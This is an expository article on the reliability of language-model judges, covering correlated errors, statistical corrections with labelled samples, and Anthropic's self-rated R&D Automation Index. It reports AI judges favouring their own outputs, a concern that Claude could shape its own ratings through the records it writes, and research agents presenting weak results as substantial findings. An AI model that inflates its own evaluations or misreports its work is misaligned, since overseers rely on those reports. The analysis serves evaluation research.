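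Two forecasters' errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss a coin on every question to choose between 40% and 60%. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96. Spiro's 0.77 therefore reflects both shared blind spots and events that were hard to foresee, and the contrast with people holds only if the human range was calculated in the same way. The models were also predicting events rather than grading anyone's work.

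### The effective number of judges

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For judges, the calculation is short. Suppose *n* judges each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

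*r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n*.

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves the first as it was. An average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three judges with *r* = 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so no number of judges with *r* = 0.77 would be equivalent to more than about 1.3 independent ones. The 1.3 that Spiro gives for three models is actually this upper limit.

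The formula applies to a plain average of judges with equal error variances and equal correlations between all pairs. It also covers only errors that vary from question to question. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their combined forecast would be about 11 points too high, and adding more models with the same tendency would not reduce that error. The correlation does not measure constant bias, so judges that all add half a point to every score could still have *r* = 0.

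*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which violates the formula's assumption that they are equal, but a method without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.46.

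The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer needs known answers to find out which judge is best, so a developer without them may still be safer with a panel.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on these tasks. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as the one most annotators chose, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

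### Stronger judges, more shared errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise with much newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge chose the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set that records which response is better. The open-weight models in the table, which anyone can download, are small.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
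|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All 11 | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google did. Errors were barely correlated between strong and weak models (0.07 on average), so the panel that mixed them had the highest effective number of judges. Its vote was still less accurate than that of the three strongest models, which is possible because the effective number does not measure how many mistakes each judge makes. On a second dataset, on response safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

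Some of the correlation between strong judges' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate judges will tend to give the same right answer, and a researcher will record it as a shared mistake. If two judges have a measured accuracy of 92% and their errors are otherwise independent, a wrong key on 2% of the questions would produce a correlation of about 0.23.

Correlation also affects the statistics developers use to compare systems. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether a panel of ten open-weight judges significantly preferred the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

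A second judge can still help when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose two judges each pass 15% of wrong answers, and a developer accepts an answer only if both pass it. If the judges are independent, 2.25% of wrong answers get through. If their verdicts on wrong answers have a correlation of 0.56, 9.4% get through, which is still over a third fewer than with one judge.

### PeerRank

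*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for panels. In its system, also called PeerRank, 12 models write questions, answer all of them and score every answer from 1 to 10. A model's rank depends only on the scores it gets from the other 11.

The same judging procedure was checked on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Across the 12 models, peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.90, while the scores that models gave themselves correlated at only 0.54. On 611 mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.87.

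Self-preference may not account for all of the difference, because judges also vary in severity. A model's self-score comes from a single judge, so a harsh model will give itself a low score even if it is accurate. A peer score averages 11 judges, and any two models share ten of those judges, so differences in severity largely cancel out when peer scores are compared.

Three of PeerRank's six authors work for Caura.ai, which promotes it, and the others work at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. They have released their code and data, and they acknowledge that models may agree because they share errors. Their validation depended on answer keys, and agreement among the 12 models could not have shown that the scores reflected correctness.

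Twelve models is a small sample, and a correlation across models shows that a panel can rank them roughly correctly, not that it grades each answer correctly. One author rated 540 answers to questions the models had written, and these ratings correlated at only 0.52 with the peer scores. The panel that Chen and colleagues used to measure self-preference had the same limitation.

This also explains how PeerRank can work despite the correlations that Kohli, and Hossain and colleagues, measured. If all 12 models believe the same misconception, each will fail to mark it wrong in the others' answers. Every score will then be too high by the same amount, so the ranking will not change.

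### When to look beyond the panel

A panel can remove much of the error specific to one judge, such as its severity, its occasional lapses and, if it doesn't vote on its own work, its self-preference. It doesn't remove the mistakes that the judges share. Computed graders can share mistakes too, as when two proof checkers failed on the same input.

Disagreement within a panel is still useful. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed, but on only 63% of the rest. A developer with a limited budget for human checking could sensibly start with the items where the judges disagreed, but this would miss the 9% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method for finding such shared errors in judging factual claims. The method estimates when judges are likely to accept the same false claim and sends those acceptances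 to be checked against outside evidence.

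## Correcting a model judge with a sample of known answers

Developers who know the right answers to some questions can use them to correct a judge model in two ways. They can give the judge a reference answer to compare with the candidate model's answer, which changes its individual verdicts. Or they can measure how often the judge is wrong on a sample that people have graded, and adjust the candidate's overall score for those errors. The second method doesn't change the verdicts, but it can still give a good estimate of the candidate's accuracy.

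### Giving the judge a reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts in April 2023, with $3,000 due at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the 2023 expense is nine months' worth, or $7,875.

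The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test set whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They corrected 15 of the 40 answers by hand because those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers using the human reference, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the remaining answers with no reference, with one they had written themselves, or with the human one.

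The table gives each judge's agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as error consistency. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
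| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, as step 2 of the objection predicts. Having the judges write their own references first did not reliably help, because a judge that gets the question wrong then compares the candidate's answer with its own mistake. With a human reference, the judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could judge better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

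Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether it matters that a person wrote the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers as references, and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers edited the human references to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21, as the judges began marking correct answers wrong. Whether a reference is correct therefore matters more than who wrote it. The researchers recommend that people at least verify model-written references, though they warn that a judge working from its own reference may favour its own answers more.

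The design can make the human references look better than they are, because the markers used the same references as the judges. A mistake in a reference could mislead both and count as agreement. The professionals checked their work carefully, so this is unlikely to explain the result, but the GPT-4 references in MT-Bench show how often a less carefully prepared answer key can be wrong.

### Correcting the pass rate

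A reference answer for every question may cost too much, and some tasks have no single right answer to write down. A developer can instead have people grade a sample of the candidate's answers. Let *p* be the candidate's true accuracy and *q* the share of all its answers that the judge passes. The shares of right and wrong answers that the judge passes, *s* and *f* in the first section, are usually called its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Since the judge's passes include both right and wrong answers,

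*q* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives *q* − FPR = *p*(TPR − FPR), and therefore

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classical correction for measurement error. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the candidate's answers, and the sample gives a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The candidate's estimated accuracy is then (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 0.67.

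But suppose the developer measured those rates on an older model's answers, and the judge shares more mistakes with the new candidate than with the older model. If the judge's FPR for the new candidate is 0.50, the same pass rate gives an accuracy of (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.50. Because the pass rate is the same in both cases, the labelled sample must come from the candidate under test. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume this in their method.

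*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme case of the ceiling that Soboroff warned about. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right and passes any answer that matches its own. Every candidate also gets those 80 right, so candidates differ only on the other 20. A candidate with 90 right answers matches the judge on the 80 questions both got right and the ten both got wrong, so it scores 90. A candidate with 95 right answers scores 85, and a perfect one scores 80. The judge therefore ranks them in exactly the wrong order. The formula still gives the true accuracy if the rates are right. For the candidate with 95 right answers, TPR is 80/95 and FPR is 1, and the formula gives 0.95.

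A judge with a high overall agreement rate can still give an inaccurate pass rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the correct verdicts on a share *r* of answers, its pass rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. To be sure of correctly ranking two candidates whose accuracies differ by two percentage points, a developer would need a judge with more than 99% agreement on each.

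### When the judge adds precision

Since TPR and FPR come from a sample, they are uncertain, and the formula magnifies the uncertainty. If the judge has graded so many answers that *q* is practically exact, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[*p*² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the labelled sample. With 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the standard error is about 6.0 percentage points. If the developer had ignored the judge and simply reported that 67 of the 100 labelled answers were right, it would have been 4.7 points. The correction has removed the judge's bias but produced a less precise estimate than the labels gave on their own. A weighted average of the two estimates is better than either, with a standard error of about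 3.7 points.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a test for certifying a model. A developer chooses a minimum accuracy *p*₀ and a tolerable risk, such as 5%, of certifying a model that falls short of it. The test first works out the pass rate that a candidate with accuracy *p*₀ would get from this judge:

*q*₀ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)*p*₀.

The candidate's actual pass rate must exceed *q*₀ by a margin. For a 5% risk and *N* answers graded by the judge, the margin is

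1.645 × √[*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*N* + *p*₀² · TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + (1 − *p*₀)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀].

Suppose the developer in the example wants to certify an accuracy of at least 60%, and the judge has graded 10,000 answers. Then *q*₀ is 0.66. If the developer treated the judge's error rates as exact, the second and third terms would be zero and the threshold would be a pass rate of 66.8%, which the candidate's 70% exceeds. Including those terms raises the threshold to 72.4%, so the developer can't certify the candidate, even though the best estimate of its accuracy is 67%.

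In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, the test kept the rate of false certification at about the chosen 5%. Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when samples are very small or failures are rare.

They also derive a condition for when the test is more likely to certify a good model than a test based on the human labels alone. The condition depends mainly on the gap between TPR and FPR. In this example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 fails it, while the judge in the first section, with 0.97 and 0.15, meets it. A test that used the judge's true rates would beat every practical method they tried, and they call the difference the "oracle gap". A developer can narrow this gap by labelling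 more answers.

Shen and colleagues instead estimate the candidate's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, confining the judge's error rates to plausible ranges calculated from the labelled sample. This biases the estimate slightly but reduces its random variation. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the simpler methods. A version that allows the judge's error rates to vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

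### The factor-of-two limit

Human labels are the expensive part, so developers want to know how many of them a judge can save. Dorner and colleagues answer this for prediction-powered inference, a general method of combining a few labels with many judge verdicts. Let *p*ₗ be the share of labelled answers that are right, and *q*ₗ the share of the same answers that the judge passes. The estimate is

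*p*ₗ + λ(*q* − *q*ₗ),

where *q* is the judge's pass rate on a much larger set of unlabelled answers. If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the method raises the estimate. The weight λ determines how much it does so. At λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge.

Let *R* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with the best choice of λ, *n* labels are worth at most

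*n* / (1 − *R*²)

labels used without a judge, however many answers the judge grades. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better when verdicts are simply pass or fail and people label a random sample. For the judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, *R*² is about 0.38, so 100 labels are worth about 162. If the judge shares more of the candidate's mistakes and its FPR is 0.50, they are worth only about 124.

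By the main theorem, *R*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate answers correctly. The judge can then cut the number of labels needed by at most half. When a judge grades true-or-false answers by comparing them with its own, its agreement rate equals its accuracy, so the theorem applies to any judge that does better than chance but is no more accurate than the candidate.

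A judge that meets the theorem's condition agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than a program that passes every answer. If a candidate is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, that program agrees 90% of the time, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge may still be useful, because its errors fall on different answers. Suppose it fails all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. It too agrees 90% of the time, and 100 labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as 180 labels alone. If it instead fails 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, its agreement is still 90%, but the 100 labels are only as informative as about 125.

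The limit also held in experiments. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time to grade others on MMLU, with the judge's own answers as the key, and calculated the best possible saving. It exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, the factor came close to two for some candidates but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail increased the savings, but the factor stayed below two when Llama-3.1-405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

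The theorem has several exceptions. It doesn't cover the method of Shen and colleagues, which accepts some bias, but the improvements they report are modest. A more important exception is a task that is much easier to check than to do. For example, the judge in the first section gave the correct verdict about 95% of the time on a candidate with 80% accuracy. With that judge, 100 labels would be as useful as about 320 without it.

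Developers can create this situation deliberately by supplying reference answers, which make checking easier than answering. Reference answers also save money, because developers can use a good one to grade every later candidate, whereas the labels that measure a judge's error rates apply only to the candidate whose answers people labelled.

### Biases that more comparisons can't reveal

Some developers try to correct a judge without any labels. If they suspect that it prefers long answers, for example, they fit a statistical model that includes a term for length and then remove its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's comparisons contain no information about how large this effect is. In the model they study, a judge that sees answer *a* before answer *b* prefers *a* with probability

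σ(θₐ − θ_b + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*_b) + κ),

where σ is the logistic function, θ is an answer's quality, *x* is its length and κ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. The coefficient *c* is the judge's bias towards length. If someone adds δ*x* to the quality of every answer and subtracts δ from *c*, the two changes cancel out and every probability stays the same.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time, whichever comes first. The long answer may be one unit better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add one unit for length. More comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. When Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 48 sets of real comparisons, changing the assumed bias made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

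Statistical software will still return a value for *c*, because the usual method assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial answers that met this assumption. With five inexpensive judges, the corrected ranking identified more of the five best answers. The share rose by 20 to 32 percentage points, for example from 50% to 82% with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the stronger judges already ranked these answers perfectly, so the correction did not help them.

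The correction made results worse on two real datasets where longer answers tended to be better. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers, the share of the best answers identified fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 produced the rankings used as ground truth, and it may share the judge's bias toward longer answers.

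Position bias doesn't have this problem, because a developer can show the judge the same pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length by writing each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. Apart from the effect of order, any preference between the two versions must then come from the judge's length bias. This works only if the developer controls how the answers are written and the extra words add no content.

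Their other remedy is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more comparisons, the rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trial decisions. These trials used only 60 independent sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The rule was also cautious, applying the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was irrelevant to quality, even with 40 comparisons.

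### What auditors should check

All these methods depend on correct labels, and a developer may be tempted to have a model produce those too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports the agreement between a judge and the "known" scores of 54 collections of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore between one model and another. The paper acknowledges this weakness and adds that all its judges and agents came from a single model family.

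Official guidance on automated evaluation is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. More specific advice on judge models has come from Google. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three-part audit:

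- **Stability:** give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Agreement with experts:** compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- **Several judges:** have separate judges score separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, a judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, however many of the outputs are good. Stability is a weaker check, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help detect deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review, but this will miss any errors the models share.

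Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, disagree with Google about splitting a rubric into separate criteria. Their paper *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing a judge to grade essays, biology tasks and attempts to elicit harmful answers. A single rubric covering all criteria gave the most accurate scores, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders. Splitting the rubric consistently did worse than simpler methods. Yang and colleagues found that separate criteria reduced self-preference. Both findings can be true, because a method can make a judge less partial to its own work and still increase its overall error.

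Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and urge developers to validate their graders against domain experts before using them. In several of their tests, the judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, but the pilot study of non-experts was small. Feng and colleagues add that a developer who tries several judges should choose among them on one labelled sample and measure the winner's error rates on another, because the judge that does best on a sample was probably lucky on it.

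If an audit reports only kappa, a developer can't use it to correct a pass rate. The correction requires the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate separately, measured on the current candidate's answers and again after any training on the judge's verdicts.

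## A laboratory's own models rating its research automation

A sample of known answers can correct a judge model only if people can establish the right answers. That is difficult for the R&D Automation Index, a prototype estimate of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk, and that the field lacks standard methods.

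### The levels of automation

The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
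- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, just below the level that produced the headline figure.

The company rated the work by examining internal records, including workplace chat messages on Slack. Suppose a record shows that an engineer asked Claude why a training run was slow, answered two of its questions, rejected its first fix and accepted its second. One reader might call this supervision and choose AL4, while another might call it close direction and choose AL3. Both ratings fit the definitions, and there is no answer key to show which is correct.

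Small errors at this boundary would change the result considerably. If the rater scores one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and makes no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 is about 19%. If it scores one in four that way, the true share is about 5%.

The February figure is some evidence against errors on that scale. A model that routinely overrated Claude's role would probably have put more than 1% of the February work at AL4. So if the same model rated both months with the same instructions, constant leniency can't easily explain the rise. But as Claude does more of each task, more tasks fall near the boundary, where a slight bias in its favour can change the rating.

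### Claude as a judge of research decisions

Anthropic had already used Claude as a judge in an earlier post about automating its research, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and reported a check for bias. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

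Hindsight made it easier for the judge to assess a next step, but it might still have rated Claude's suggestions higher because of how Claude writes. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's own move had been strong, and the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

This check rules out a judge that always sides with Claude, but it could easily miss a moderate bias, because nobody knows what an impartial judge would have decided. Suppose the logistic formula that Chen and colleagues used for self-preference applies here, with a constant bias of 0.5 towards Claude. Impartial results of 39%, 52% and 13% would then become the reported 51%, 64% and 20%. The improvement between the two models would still be 13 points, but Mythos Preview would be only about level with the researchers. Even that comparison favours the model, since Anthropic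 deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, and it warns against treating the result as a like-for-like contest.

### A running time

In the same post, Anthropic also gives a measure that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. It hands each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. If the original code takes time *T*₀ and the rewritten code takes *T*₁, then

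speed-up = *T*₀ / *T*₁.

Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anyone who doubts a speed-up can time both versions of the code again, but rereading Slack messages would not settle a dispute between AL3 and AL4 in the same way.

However, the multiple means little on its own. Anthropic notes that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not measure a speed-up of real training. Anthropic considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. Those comparisons still concern a goal that someone else chose, and the correctness checks might miss a fault that speeds up the code, which would inflate the result.

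Making one part of research faster also has a limited effect on the whole. If a share *t* of a project's time goes on work that becomes 52 times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *t* + *t*/52).

If optimising code takes a fifth of the project's time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.24. This follows from Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites when it reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

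Other figures in the post show how much a fixed measure can differ from what people want to know. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A program can count the lines, but Anthropic says the count almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The score compared the weak supervisor's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured the share of this gap that was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring rubric.

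OpenAI, a rival company, has proposed a computed measure of progress that covers far more than one task. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company suggests comparing developers by how well their models predict text held back from training. For a text of *N* tokens, the short units into which a model divides text, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | all earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no judge is necessary. OpenAI reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. A fair comparison between companies would need the same text and a common unit, since models divide text differently. It would also show only how good the models had become, and not how much of the research AI had done.

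### Research judged by the original researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for people to judge whole research projects, called shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

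Both authors clearly rejected the agents' work, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They also abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had similar results.

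The reviewers knew an AI agent had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question, as a judge model can prefer its own answer. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers' faults are too obvious for bias to explain the verdicts, and they have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that other experts can disagree.

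The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So language models don't always approve work written by language models. But this doesn't show that the AI reviewers could recognise a good paper, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record.

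These rejections are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Work at AL4 has a human supervisor, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents entire projects to complete alone, which is closer to AL5. But the agents did all the engineering themselves, so a rater who divided the two projects into tasks and counted them might well conclude that Claude had led most of the work, even though neither project produced an acceptable paper.

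### METR's access to internal data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had much better access to Anthropic. It examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's models were improving, not what share of the work Claude led, so it does not replicate the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. It also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate progress.

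Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, which broadly fits the index. Staff opinion is a poor standard for numbers, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort.

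KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration. This is the opposite of the exaggeration one might expect from a company describing its product, particularly shortly before it sells shares to the public. Readers can't examine the grounds for METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks. Anthropic has also said that it will publish its September measures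 regularly.

### Independent evidence for the ratings

The four questions for any grader show what independent evidence for the index would look like.

In this verdict, a trained model assigns the level to each piece of work, and people can check its ratings on a sample. If they rated 300 randomly chosen records without seeing the model's ratings, they could estimate the share at AL4 to within about five percentage points from their own ratings alone. Comparing the two sets of ratings would also show how often the model mistakes AL3 for AL4. Two people should rate each record, because frequent disagreement between them would mean that the scale can't support a figure as precise as 26%.

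Epoch AI wrote the scale, so neither Claude nor Anthropic defined what counts as leading, but Anthropic selected the records. An outside evaluator could draw the sample instead, after deciding what counts as one task and whether a month-long project should count for more than an hour-long repair.

Claude can influence its own rating if it writes any of the records the rater uses, since its account of who did what then becomes evidence about its own role. Logs of what people typed would be better evidence. A program could count how often somebody corrected Claude or took over from it, although it couldn't tell an important correction from a trivial one. Anthropic could also have the same unchanged model rate every month's work, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for changes in the research.

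**Does the score measure what people want to know?** The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how fast the work gets done, and it can rise without Claude taking over anything that people used to do. Suppose Claude leads one of a company's 100 tasks, and the company then gives it 34 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 35 of 134, or 26%. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for such work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought those fixes would have taken a person four years. To measure speed, the company could randomly assign comparable tasks to researchers with and without Claude and record how long each task takes.

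Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures like the index. They could do most of these checks without publishing the records, and a table of how often human and model ratings agree would give competitors little help in training a model.

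## The Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check by calculation

Anthropic's index is hard to check because nobody has an answer key for how much of a task Claude led. Two months before the index appeared, Claude contributed to a result that anyone who can differentiate a polynomial can check. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He credited the company's Claude Fable 5 model and included a short formula in the post.

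### What the conjecture claimed

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using a polynomial to compute each entry. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) sends (1, 3) to (10, 3). Its inverse, (*a*, *b*) → (*a* − *b*², *b*), is also a polynomial map, and it sends (10, 3) back to (1, 3).

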